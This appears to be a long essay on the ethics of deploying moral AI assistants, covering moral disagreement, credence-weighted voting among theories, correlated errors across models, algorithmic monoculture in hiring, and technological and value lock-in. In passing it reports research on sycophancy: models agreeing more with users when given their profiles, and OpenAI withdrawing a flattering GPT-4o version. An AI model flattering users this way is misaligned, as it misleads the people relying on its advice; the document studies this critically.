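Some developers believe that the market already rewards good behaviour. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) draws on 57 interviews with AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, which included questions about trade-offs between their goals. One interviewee, whom the paper calls Davood, said that he saw no conflict between acting ethically and making money, because nobody would use a model they couldn't trust. A few others also denied that there were trade-offs, but some readily named them, such as fairness against accuracy or personalisation against privacy. Another interviewee, Erik, thought that automating a university's scholarship decisions for the government was a very bad idea and persuaded his company not to do it,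 so the system was not deployed.

Davood's claim is most plausible where a machine needs somebody's permission. A hospital or a road regulator may exclude every machine below some standard, so a small improvement near that standard can open a whole market. Cruise, conversely, lost its market after one terrible crash. The number of machines deployed may therefore rise with moral quality until the machine is acceptable, and fall after that.

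Whether deployment falls as a machine becomes more moral probably depends on whom the extra quality protects. A car that brakes sooner protects the buyer along with everyone else, and he will pay for it. Where good behaviour seems to have reduced deployment, it mainly benefited someone other than the person choosing the machine. The self-sacrificing car saves pedestrians, a candid assistant helps the other party to a quarrel, and Anthropic's limits protected people whom the department might have watched or attacked. (Candour also helps the user in the long run, but in the moment she may notice only the criticism.) If this is right, Davood and Bonnefon needn't disagree, because "trustworthy" to a customer mainly means that the machine won't harm the customer.

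### Moral disagreement as a barrier to release

The car surveys are unusual because most respondents agreed about which car was more moral. On many other questions, some customers would consider a machine an improvement and others would consider it wrong. Reiter and colleagues report the objection that universal agreement on an ethical theory for machines is impossible, and Formosa and Ryan's answer that people disagree just as much about human decisions. That answer shows that disagreement is no reason to give up building such machines, but it doesn't help a developer with customers who reject the result.

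Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, distinguishes three ways for a machine to decide when the people affected disagree.

A *moral solution* applies a moral theory or principle and largely ignores who believes what. The designer may pick the theory she thinks is true, look for principles that everyone already accepts, or ask what people would accept under fair conditions, such as not knowing their own place in society. Robinson points out that people can disagree about this last method too. One might claim that people who didn't know whether they would be passengers or pedestrians would choose cars that minimise deaths, but real buyers know they will be passengers.

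A *compromise solution* aims for a fair outcome. This suits clashes of taste, where neither side is mistaken, such as when one partner wants to ski on holiday and the other wants to snorkel. An *epistemic solution* treats people's opinions as evidence. If one friend thinks the cinema is open and the other thinks it is closed, a machine with no other information might put the chance that it is open at 50%. But if the machine has conclusive evidence that the cinema is closed, respect for the mistaken friend's opinion is no reason to send them there.

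Robinson thinks moral disagreement is especially hard because it isn't obvious whether to treat people's opinions as evidence or to look for a compromise between them. She assumes that moral questions have true answers, which favours treating opinions as evidence, but people also resent having other people's values imposed on them, which favours compromise. She argues that the choice should depend on moral risk.

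Kyle Bogosian proposes building moral uncertainty into the machine. According to Boddington and colleagues' introduction to his paper, he adopts a voting procedure from the philosopher William MacAskill that gives each moral theory influence over the decision according to its *credence*, the degree of belief that it is correct. Such a machine isn't committed to any one theory, so fewer customers would have reason to reject it outright.

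The simplest way to combine moral theories is to score each option under each theory, multiply each score by the credence in that theory, and add the results. Suppose a man asks an assistant whether to tell his dying mother that his brother is in prison. The assistant has 60% credence in a theory on which only happiness matters and 40% in one that forbids deception.

| Option | Happiness theory | Honesty theory | Weighted score |
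|---|---|---|---|
| Say that his brother is travelling | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Say truthfully that his brother can't come but sends his love | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Tell her everything | 0 | 10 | 4 |

The middle answer has the highest total by a wide margin. But adding the scores assumes that both theories use the same scale, and there is no obvious way to weigh a mother's distress against a lie. If the honesty theory's scores ran from 0 to 1,000 instead, the assistant would recommend telling her everything, even though neither theory's ranking had changed.

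Ecoffet and Lehman tried two solutions to this. In *Nash voting*, every theory has the same budget of votes to use for or against actions, and the machine weights the votes by its credence in each theory. This removes the problem of scale, but a theory can vote tactically. The happiness theory rates the lie only slightly above the middle answer, but its best strategy would be to use all its votes on the lie. The lie would then beat full disclosure by 60 to 40, and the middle answer would get no votes. Ecoffet and Lehman call this flaw "No Compromise". In *variance voting*, the machine rescales the scores so that every theory's scores have the same spread, then adds them up, weighted by credence. In the example, this selects the middle answer whichever scale the honesty theory uses.

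Boddington and colleagues doubt the whole approach. It assumes that one moral theory is correct and that each candidate has some probability of being that theory, as if ethics were an unfinished science. People who judge acts by their consequences will find the arithmetic more natural than people who think some acts are always forbidden. A developer could also keep a human in charge of the difficult cases. And a procedure for choosing between theories may be political rather than moral, since it settles the claims of rival groups without determining which is right.

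### Less moral or only less partisan

A machine of Bogosian's kind might be used more widely by giving up some moral quality, or it might just be fairer to people who disagree. In the example about the dying mother, the loss of quality is small. Someone who cares only about happiness would give the middle answer nine out of ten, and so would someone who cares only about honesty. Each would give her own machine's answer ten and would hate the other's. If 60% of families would accept an assistant built on the happiness theory and 90% would accept the compromise, the compromise does more good even by the happiness theory's scores, because 0.9 × 9 is 8.1 and 0.6 × 10 is 6.

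The example works because it has a good middle answer. If each theory had given that answer two out of ten, the weighted sum would have favoured the lie, and the machine would have been as partisan as one built on the happiness theory alone. In other cases the middle answer is bad. Some people believe that a wife should go back to a violent husband. An assistant that moved halfway towards their view would be less moral than one that told her to get help, and it would gain their approval by serving her worse.

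Ecoffet and Lehman allow a designer to set the credences from her own beliefs or by surveying the people concerned. If she uses the survey as evidence about which theory is true, the machine is an epistemic solution in Robinson's sense, and she should discount opinions that rest on ignorance or self-interest. If she uses it to give everyone a fair say, the machine is a compromise, and she has a reason to count every opinion. The program could be the same in both cases, but only the designer who is looking for the truth can claim that her machine is likely to be more moral than a partisan one. The designer who wants a compromise can claim that hers is fairer to the people who have to live with its decisions.

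A company interested mainly in sales volume has a third option, which is to weight each theory by the number of customers who hold it. It could even give every customer a machine that shares his own morality, and would then lose almost no customers over the machine's morals. Assistants already move in this direction when they know more about their users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user just before his question made fourteen models, on average, seven percentage points more likely to agree with him when they shouldn't have. A violent husband who asked such an assistant about his marriage would be more likely to hear that he was in the right.

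## Scale: errors are copied along with improvements

An assistant that tells one violent husband he was in the right will probably tell thousands of others the same. The volume argument applies to bad effects as well as good ones. If Machine A causes one more serious harm per 10,000 consultations than what its users would otherwise have relied on, a billion consultations add 100,000 serious harms.

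### How much evidence a small improvement needs

The earlier estimate of 1.5 million people in each group assumed that only ten in 10,000 would come to serious harm without an assistant. If the figure is 100 in 10,000, chance variation is larger and the trial must be larger too. For the same 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of consultations in each half of the trial must be about

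n = 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₀ − p₁)²

where p₀ is the rate of harm without the machine and p₁ is the rate with it.

| Harms prevented per 10,000 | Consultations needed in each half |
|---|---|
| 50 (Machine B) | 4,700 |
| 10 | 148,000 |
| 1 (Machine A) | 15.5 million |
| 0.5 | 62 million |

Because the formula squares the difference, halving the improvement roughly quadruples the size of the trial needed to confirm it. A's improvement is a fiftieth of B's, so A needs a trial more than 3,000 times larger. If the developer used only a million consultations in each half of the trial, chance alone would typically shift the result by about 1.4 harms per 10,000. A machine that caused one extra harm in 10,000 would look better than the baseline nearly a quarter of the time.

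A's users could supply the 31 million cases, which is about 3% of a billion. But the developer would have to choose at random who got the assistant, and chat logs don't record whether the woman who went back to her partner was safe a year later.

A consequentialist may reply that nobody needs 95% confidence to act. If the odds are three to one that A prevents one harm per 10,000 consultations rather than causing one, releasing it prevents 50,000 harms on average. That reasoning is sound but incomplete, because the developer makes this bet only once. The same machine handles all billion consultations, so there is a one-in-four chance that releasing it causes 100,000 harms.

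### Why shared errors don't cancel

Suppose two common medicines are dangerous together, and 10,000 people in a city want to know whether they can combine them. If each person asks a different friend, and each friend has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 100 people get dangerous advice, and hardly ever more than 130. If they all ask one assistant, which has a 1% chance of having learned the wrong answer, there is a 99% chance that nobody gets dangerous advice and a 1% chance that all 10,000 do. The expected number is 100 either way. The difference matters if the harms compound, for instance because the city's hospitals can treat 100 poisonings in a week but not 10,000.

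This is a *correlated error*, the same mistake made in many cases at once because one system, or similar systems, decide them all. If *N* decisions each have an error with standard deviation σ, and any two errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

The second term shrinks towards zero as *N* grows because independent errors largely cancel. The first term stays the same because averaging doesn't remove a mistake common to every decision. With 10,000 independent decisions, the standard deviation of the average is 0.01σ. If the decisions have a correlation of only 0.1, it is about 0.32σ, roughly the same as for ten independent decisions, and another million decisions would barely change it.

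*Different Models, Shared Failures* (2026) rearranges the same formula to work out how many independent programs a set of similar ones is worth:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The programs mark out structures in medical images. On average, a set of four was worth between 1.6 and 2.9, depending on the task.

People's errors are correlated too. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that recruiters tend to overrate good-looking candidates and underrate those with foreign accents. Replacing people with a machine therefore strengthens a correlation that already existed. Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2018) warn in *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics* that minor but systematic mistakes can become very serious when a machine works on a global scale. The kind of error may also change. They add that people have learned to predict and manage one another's mistakes,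 whereas machines often fail where a person wouldn't.

### Asking a second machine

A cautious user might consult two assistants from different companies. How much this helps depends on how often they make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models had both got wrong. On one set, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. On another, with 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. Matches were more common between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies. Consulting the two best assistants may therefore give less protection against shared errors than consulting two mediocre ones, though the answers will be right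 more often.

Later tests mostly agree. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) finds a correlation of 0.77 between different models' errors. By the formula above, that makes three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters (the paper gives 1.3). In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which tested rough numerical estimates, the correlation was 0.59, and 30 models were equivalent to 1.65 independent ones.

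None of these tasks is much like a personal dilemma, but the one in *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. Sixteen models were given fifteen invented psychotherapy cases, and each was asked to write as an experienced supervisor advising a colleague. Together, their responses had as much variety as 1.69 distinct readings of a case, compared with 1.43 for repeated runs of a single model. Several readings of such a case can be defensible, so this measures how similar the responses were, not whether they were wrong. But a woman who asked sixteen assistants about her marriage and heard much the same from all of them might reasonably but wrongly feel that she had sixteen separate opinions.

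However, *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found that while the deviations of eight models correlated at 0.90 on average, those of Claude and Google's Gemini correlated at only 0.12 with each other and below 0.20 with the rest. Those two also performed best, the opposite of what Kim and colleagues' result would suggest. On moral questions, *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that companies' models differ in which considerations they emphasise, though at every major company the larger models' answers were further from those of a human sample. That study used few responses and only one sample of people, so it is much less certain that models' moral errors converge than that their factual errors do.

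### One system, many employers

Most research on the social effects of correlated errors is about hiring, where *algorithmic monoculture* means that many employers use the same or similar screening software. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a way to measure whether the same people then fail everywhere. They divide the share of people who fail every system by the share expected if the failures were unrelated. If 10% of applicants fail each of two systems, the expected share who fail both is 1%. If 4% fail both, the ratio is four.

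In the experiments, systems trained on the same data generally had higher ratios than systems trained on separate samples. Building on the same large pre-trained model had mixed effects, and for images it lowered the ratio. The ratios were higher for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that compared only groups could miss people whom every system failed.

Four years later, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied records of about four million real applications to 156 employers, all screened by one vendor, pymetrics. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as appetite for risk, and pymetrics builds a model for each client from the results of its current employees. A model recommends against 42% of applications on average, and employers seldom look at those. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% got no recommendation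 at all. If the ten decisions were independent and made at the average rate, about one person in 6,000 would get none. This comparison is rough, because people who apply ten times may be weaker candidates or choose harder jobs. By contrast, when researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms, the pattern of rejections was about what independent decisions would produce.

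Even the excluded applicants were employable by the vendor's own standards. When pymetrics ran 939 applicants through 495 of its models, each applicant passed at least 52. To bring the risk of total rejection below one in a thousand, an applicant would need to apply for 25 jobs similar to those she had tried, compared with ten if the decisions were independent.

If firms used different language models, fewer applicants would be rejected by every firm, but the number would still be far higher than if the firms decided independently. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, twenty firms with the same job description each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When all the firms used the same model, 75% of applicants got no interviews. When each firm picked a model at random, about 20% got none, compared with the 0.3% expected if the firms chose applicants independently.

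Hedden and Raghavan think critics have made too much of this. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people end up without work whether or not the firms share an algorithm. A shared algorithm changes which ten, and there is no general reason to expect them to come from one race or sex more often. Rejection by one firm also doesn't mean rejection by all, because once that firm hires its top candidate, the runner-up is top of the next firm's list. Kim and colleagues found that applicants who were hired got jobs they liked better when all firms used one model, because a candidate whom every firm wants can choose her favourite.

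This defence depends on jobs being scarce, so it doesn't apply to advice. When an assistant misunderstands one user, nobody else gets the good advice she missed. If it misreads people who write in a certain dialect, they get worse advice each time they ask, and perhaps from its competitors too.

A shared system can make decisions worse on average, not just for some people. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove that this can happen even when the system is more accurate than each firm's own judgement. Suppose two firms hire one person each, in turn, from three candidates, one of whom is outstanding. Each firm's recruiter spots her half the time and otherwise ranks the three at random. A shared algorithm spots her 70% of the time and otherwise also ranks them at random. If both firms use their recruiters, she goes unhired one time in twelve. If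 both use the algorithm, she goes unhired one time in ten, because when it ranks her last, the second firm uses the same ranking instead of making a separate judgement. Yet neither firm would gain if it alone went back to its recruiter, since its chance of hiring her would fall from 45% to 41%.

The loss in this example is small, and that appears to be typical. Hedden and Raghavan cite a result that firms choosing freely between shared and independent rankings always do at least half as well as they would under the best arrangement, and usually much better. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise concludes that monoculture poses no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it studies. A vendor could also combine many independent rankings into one, which worked best in Hedden and Raghavan's simulations. But they assumed the rankings' errors were independent,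 and the vote on Colombian law shows how little combining may achieve when errors are shared.

### Who is harmed when the average improves

Averages can conceal unequal treatment even when nobody is excluded. Across all its positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio of those rates is 0.90, and American regulators start to suspect discrimination when it falls below 0.8. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8 by a statistically significant margin in about one in ten positions. Those positions received a quarter of the applications from Black applicants.

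The same could be true of Machine A. Suppose one in ten of its consultations is with a woman who has a violent partner. It causes eight serious harms per 10,000 of these consultations and prevents two per 10,000 of the rest. Over a billion consultations, it prevents 180,000 harms in the larger group and causes 80,000 in the smaller one. The net figure is 100,000 harms prevented, as in the original example, but the women with violent partners would be better off if nobody had released the machine.

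Some philosophers reject adding up harms and benefits across people. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon argues that an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. In his theory each objection must come from a single person's point of view, so a crowd can't combine its small complaints into a large one. He imagines Jones, who is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station and receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we must rescue him at once however many people are watching, because no viewer's complaint is nearly as serious as his.

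The example fits some machines better than A. An assistant that saved a billion people a minute each on their emails, and encouraged ten of them to kill themselves, would be like a station that left Jones where he was. But A prevents harms as serious as those it causes, and where people on both sides have equally strong claims, Scanlon favours the larger group. Judged by its results, the 180,000 people A spares from serious harm seem to outweigh the 80,000 it harms. If we instead compare each person's prospects before the release, the women in the smaller group have the strongest objection, because each of their consultations adds eight chances in 10,000 of serious harm, while each of the others removes only two. Philosophers who accept Scanlon's general approach disagree about which of these comparisons to make.

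Kathleen Creel, a co-author of both hiring studies, has applied Scanlon's theory to monoculture. On Hedden and Raghavan's account of her argument, people excluded by a shared system could reasonably reject that system if an inexpensive alternative would reduce exclusion rather than just shift it to others. She suggests that firms add some randomness to their screening. In A's case, the developer could perhaps recognise when a user is in danger and refer her to a trained counsellor.

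Scanlon's critics doubt that anyone can avoid adding up different people's complaints. Alastair Norcross points out in *Comparing Harms* (1997) that a lower national speed limit would save lives, yet most people don't think a society must adopt one, even though the higher limit offers only convenience. Derek Parfit, who was sympathetic to much of Scanlon's theory, urged him to drop the ban on combining complaints. A defender can answer that nearly every driver also benefits from getting home sooner, which makes the higher limit easier to justify to each of them, whereas the women in the example get no such benefit from A.

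Consequentialists answer that the larger group consists of individuals too. Withholding A to spare 80,000 people means that 180,000 others come to harm, and each of them could ask why her injury counted for less. Someone who thinks that harms to people already in danger are worse can give those harms extra weight and still add up the totals. The weight would have to be more than 2.25 before A did more harm than good, so the disagreement would then be about the weight. But consequentialists also have the strongest reason to look for a third option, because a version of A that sent the smaller group elsewhere would prevent 180,000 harms and cause none.

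### Corrections that reach every copy

That third option points to an advantage machines have over people. Suppose A handles its billion consultations in a year, and its bad advice to women in danger harms about 220 of them a day. If the developer finds and corrects the fault after a month, every user gets better advice from then on, and more than nine-tenths of the year's harm is prevented. Nobody could retrain a million human advisers as quickly, because some would miss the training, others would forget it, and new ones would arrive with the old habits. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to detect and remove when a single algorithm makes all the decisions.

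In December 2023 a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that was being towed at an odd angle, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same truck. Both had misjudged how the truck would move. Nobody was hurt, and within about a month the company had updated the software of its whole fleet. Two human drivers would have been less likely to make the same mistake, but if they had, only those two would have learned from it.

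A developer can correct only the errors that somebody notices. Two cars hitting one truck is hard to miss, but detecting one extra harm in 10,000 consultations takes a trial of millions. The reply is therefore strongest for large, obvious errors and weakest for the small ones that determine whether A is an improvement. Using a second model to check the first doesn't solve this. When Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers, the graders overrated models less accurate than themselves because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too.

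Widespread use of a single system can also remove the evidence that it is wrong. Hedden and Raghavan consider this perhaps the best objection to monoculture. If the first few recruiters to see a candidate's profile happen to scroll past it, a hiring platform may stop showing it, and nobody will learn that she was good. In their simulations, people repeatedly chose whichever of two options had the better record so far. When everyone shared one record, society failed to identify the better option more often than when separate groups kept their own. A developer could test options that look worse, but each test is likely to leave a user worse off. Similarly, if everyone brings their dilemmas to A, nobody will be left to show how people fare without it.

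A correction also changes every copy, and it can be wrong. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew it in under an hour and a half, but many of the machines had to be repaired by hand. Developers can limit this risk by releasing an update to a small share of users first, though everyone else then keeps the old fault a little longer.

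Somebody must also be willing and able to make the correction, which can be difficult when later products depend on the old behaviour. OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days, but only after users had made the fault embarrassing. A vendor has less incentive to act when the people harmed are not its customers. A rejected applicant rarely learns that the same games counted against her at ten firms, and an employer who never met her has no reason to complain to the vendor.

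## Lock-in: how an early machine affects later ones

*Lock-in* is the process by which an early machine or moral standard becomes hard or impossible to replace. Once enough people and organisations depend on the way a machine works, its developer may be unable to replace it, even if the developer can still correct it. The volume argument doesn't account for lock-in, because one of its premises is that B is not deployed. But if B is never deployed because A came out first, A has prevented 100,000 harms and also blocked a machine that would have prevented five million at the same volume.

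An early machine can become locked in through the market, where having users attracts more users, and through institutions, which write laws and contracts to fit the machine they know. It can also become locked in morally, if people come to regard what it does as the proper standard and stop asking for anything better.

### How a market locks in

The economist Brian Arthur explained the market mechanism in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). He had introduced it in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) with the example of an island where everyone gets a car at about the same time and no law sets which side of the road to use. At first people drive on both sides. Once slightly more of them happen to use the left, the left becomes safer and others switch to it. Soon everyone drives on the left, even if the right would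 have been better.

In the full model, buyers arrive one at a time, and each picks one of two technologies and keeps it. Suppose the choice is between petrol cars and steam cars. Arthur thinks steam might have been the better technology. Half the buyers prefer petrol and half prefer steam, and they arrive in random order. Each kind of car becomes more valuable as more people buy it, because its makers learn from experience. The table uses figures from Puffert's *Path dependence*, an introduction to the subject by an economic historian. *P* and *S* are the numbers of petrol and steam cars already sold.

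| | Value of a petrol car | Value of a steam car |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer who prefers petrol | 10 + 0.1*P* | 8 + 0.1*S* |
| Buyer who prefers steam | 8 + 0.1*P* | 10 + 0.1*S* |

While sales are close, each buyer takes the car she prefers, so petrol's lead rises or falls by one at random with each sale. But once petrol is more than 20 cars ahead, its popularity is worth more than the two points by which a steam enthusiast prefers steam. He buys petrol too, and so does everyone after him, so the lead can only grow. Steam wins in the same way if it gets more than 20 ahead. In general, a technology is locked in once its lead exceeds the strength of the other side's preference divided by the value that each extra adopter adds.

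One side must eventually get that far ahead. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* describes the process as a random walk between two absorbing barriers, where the walk stops for good on reaching either one. With these figures, reaching a barrier takes about 400 buyers on average. The odds are even at the start, but a lead of ten cars gives petrol about a three in four chance of locking in. If popularity made each car less attractive, for instance by pushing up the price of its fuel, neither would lock in and they would share the market about equally.

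Neither car is better for everyone in that version, so it does little harm if petrol wins by luck. Arthur also considered a case in which all users have the same tastes, and one technology starts ahead but the other would improve faster with use. This case is closer to Machines A and B.

| Previous adopters | 0 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of A to the next user | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
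| Value of B to the next user | 4 | 13 | 22 | 31 |

The first user would get 10 from A and 4 from B, so she chooses A. For the second user, A is worth slightly more and B is still worth 4, so she also chooses A, as does every later user. Each user chooses the option worth more to her, but a hundred users get a total value of 1,495 from A when they would have got 1,885 if they had all used B.

Helping B early is much cheaper than helping it late. Before anyone has adopted A, a sponsor could get B started by paying its first twenty users a total of 63 to make up the difference. Once A has a hundred users, the sponsor would have to pay about 435. Arthur advises a government with a clear favourite to support it at the start, because a small subsidy has no effect after the other technology has locked in.

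The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis think such failures are rare. If B is so valuable, they argue, its owner can sell it below cost at first and make the money back later. Puffert answers that the owner would have to know in advance how the values will grow, and nobody knows that about an untried technology. The owner of a moral machine may also be unable to recover the early losses, however much good the machine would do. The values in the table are values to the adopter, but much of B's benefit may go to the other party in a quarrel, or to pedestrians, and the owner can't charge them for it.

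The evidence for the best-known example of lock-in, the QWERTY keyboard, is weaker than its reputation suggests. An inventor designed the layout in the 1870s partly to stop the keys of an early typewriter from jamming, and typists still use it. In 1983 Arthur repeated a report that a rival layout, Dvorak, was 35% faster. Liebowitz and Margolis later showed that the experiments behind such claims were dubious, and cited studies that put the advantage at 6% or less. Latecomers also sometimes win. The Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur* illustrates lock-in with Facebook's victory over Myspace and Google's over Yahoo and AltaVista, but Facebook and Google both arrived after those rivals.

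AI assistants fit Arthur's model only partly. Its buyers choose once, but someone who dislikes an assistant can open another in a minute and keep using both. Switching is harder for a company that has built its software around one assistant, or for a person whose assistant remembers two years of conversations. Some users are also attached to a particular assistant, as the protests over GPT-4o's withdrawal showed. Even so, a market alone seems unlikely to keep out an assistant that users can see is much better, though it could more easily keep out one whose superiority they don't notice.

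### Laws and contracts that fit the first machine

The standard railway gauge, four feet eight and a half inches, comes from horse-drawn coal carts near Newcastle. George Stephenson had worked with it there and used it again for his railways. Engineers have usually favoured a wider gauge, according to Puffert, but each new line needed to connect with its neighbours, and over half of the world's railways now use Stephenson's gauge. Britain's Great Western Railway had built lines more than seven feet wide, and its locomotives did better in official trials in 1845. But Stephenson's gauge already had about seven times as much track, and in 1846 Parliament made it compulsory for most new passenger lines. The Great Western converted its last broad track in 1892.

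A rule can outlast the reasons for it. Kenward and Sinclair (2021), in *Machine morality, moral progress, and the looming environmental disaster*, cite the legal scholar Simon Deakin on "frozen accidents" in English employment law. Judges and legislators wrote some of its rules for masters and servants, and these became hard to remove because later rules relied on them. People also tend to find reasons for whatever arrangement they already have. Kenward and Sinclair expect the same of moral machines, since both law and machines provide standard judgements about how to behave.

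Car regulations show how lock-in can affect a new machine. American safety standards assumed that every car had a human driver and required controls for one. In 2022 General Motors asked the government for an exemption for the Origin, a robotaxi it planned to build without a steering wheel or pedals. It still had no exemption in July 2024, when it dropped the Origin in favour of a modified ordinary car, citing regulatory uncertainty as one reason.

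A hospital group could exclude Machine B in a similar way. Suppose it has used A for three years, and its next contract requires any assistant to do what A does, including never giving a patient a numerical risk. B would not qualify, because one of the ways it prevents harm is by telling patients their risks. The group could avoid this by specifying results, such as the number of patients who come to harm, and by setting an expiry date for the rule. Institutional lock-in therefore depends partly on how the rules are written. But small improvements in results are hard to measure, which gives officials a reason to specify features instead.

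### Machines that repeat present morality

Kenward and Sinclair worry mainly that moral machines could slow moral progress. Engineers who build a moral machine have to give it values. Human rights are too general to settle whether a car should protect its passenger or a pedestrian, and people trust machines that make the same judgments they do. A company that wants customers will therefore build in roughly the values its customers already have. Kenward and Sinclair say the machine will then "calcify" those values, because people who ask it moral questions will sometimes follow its advice when they might have listened to a reformer.

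They rely on a minimal principle of progress because they don't claim to know which values are right. If they did know, engineers could simply program those values. Under this principle, a change in values is progress if it leads people to act in ways that make suffering on a catastrophic scale much less likely, without a corresponding rise in human rights violations. Other changes may also be progress. Their example is the environment, where they think most people's values are still inadequate to the danger.

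Reformers have often started as a small minority and won by argument, example and personal sacrifice, but these methods can't sway a person who has handed the decision to a machine. Kenward and Sinclair compare handing over a decision in this way to how some non-religious Jews ask a rabbi to settle a medical dilemma for them. They also note that people who rely on automatic systems can lose both the ability and the will to decide for themselves.

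Kenward and Sinclair argue that programming a machine with more progressive values is not an easy solution. An engineer has no obvious authority to choose which progressive values everyone should hear. People also tend to resent those who seem to claim moral superiority, and they discount the opinions of outsiders, including machines. Kenward and Sinclair had found no research testing whether people react this way to machines that give moral advice, so this part of their argument is a prediction.

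The comparison with a reformer is the weak point, because an assistant may also replace the advice of a bigoted relative. Suppose ten people in a hundred hold a view that everyone will later accept, sixty hold the ordinary view of their time, and thirty hold a worse one. An assistant that persuades everyone of the ordinary view improves the opinions of thirty people and worsens those of ten. Anyone who measured its effect that year would call it an improvement, but those ten would have persuaded the rest. An assistant with the opinions considered respectable in 1750 might have told many slave owners to be less cruel, while telling the few who had doubts about slavery that they needn't worry.

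How far this applies to a real assistant depends on how it handles moral questions. An assistant that gives a verdict puts its own view in place of the user's, while one that sets out the best arguments on each side may introduce the user to a minority view that nobody in their town holds. Kenward and Sinclair acknowledge that progressive machines might sometimes help, and that machines can support human decisions without computing moral values. In 2021 they said they couldn't assess how serious the risk was because few machines were making moral decisions, but researchers now have many millions of conversations to study.

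### Feedback between users and models

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) try to use such evidence in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. They suspect that language models learn opinions from people, repeat them to other people with added authority, and then learn them again from what those people write. If so, a population could become very confident of something false.

Their mathematical model has one assistant and *n* users, all trying to estimate the same number. Each user keeps making her own measurements, which contain random errors. The assistant combines all the users' beliefs and tells everyone the result, and each user combines that with her own measurements. She treats the assistant's answer as independent evidence, although it already includes what she told it earlier. She therefore counts some evidence twice, and the assistant then learns from her inflated confidence. If the assistant gives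 each user's belief a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the assistant's belief a weight of λ₂, the group is certain to end up with a wrong answer when

nλ₁λ₂ > 1

With 100 users, weights λ₁ and λ₂ just above 0.1 are enough for lock-in. Each round trip between the assistant and the users multiplies a belief's apparent precision by nλ₁λ₂. If that factor is 1.1, a hundred round trips multiply the precision nearly 14,000 times, while the users' own evidence only accumulates steadily. Errors in the earliest measurements then outweigh everything that people learn afterwards. If the factor is 0.9, early errors fade and the group finds the truth.

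In the model, nobody notices the double counting. Qiu and colleagues accept that people give each opinion less weight when it comes from a larger group, so a billion users don't automatically meet the condition. They add that fact-checking, and abilities that AI models acquire without learning from people, would work against lock-in.

Another simulation used a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, to play 100 people with different views on topics from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy of the model read everyone's opinions and acted as an expert they consulted. In the run described in most detail, about the legacy of the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, opinions at first fell into two camps, and after 200 rounds nearly everyone was close to one extreme. Opinions on all four topics ended near one extreme or the other. This shows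 that the loop can operate in ordinary language, but it is weak evidence about people. One model played every part, so the simulated people shared its habits, and they received no new facts that might have changed their minds.

The most interesting evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 real conversations that 167,000 people had with OpenAI's models through another website over roughly a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts that people mentioned, picked out the 2.5% most closely related to morality, politics or religion, and measured how varied they were. The variety fell over the year among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. They also examined three dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model, and on their main measure the trend turned downwards at each one.

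A separate analysis covered the most active 1% of users. All six measures suggested that variety fell after a version change, but only two of the results were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. Three dates are a small sample, and something else may have changed at about the same time. People may also type about a narrower range of things without narrowing their beliefs, much less adopting false ones.

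### Value lock-in

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill considers a more extreme outcome, *value lock-in*, an event that makes one value system, or a set of them, persist for an extremely long time. He compares society to molten glass, which people can shape until it cools, and calls the historical pattern "early plasticity, later rigidity" (quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, 2022). His main example is ancient China, where many schools of thought competed until rulers suppressed most of them. He thinks the world is now in a similar period of competition, and that new technology could end it.

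Advanced AI might make the rigid phase much longer than any before it. Human institutions change as their members die and successors reinterpret the rules. In *AGI and Lock-In*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, could preserve a detailed statement of values perfectly and run institutions that pursue those values for millions of years or more. Their claim is about technical feasibility, so it doesn't show that anyone will do this, much less that a chatbot for personal dilemmas would begin the process.

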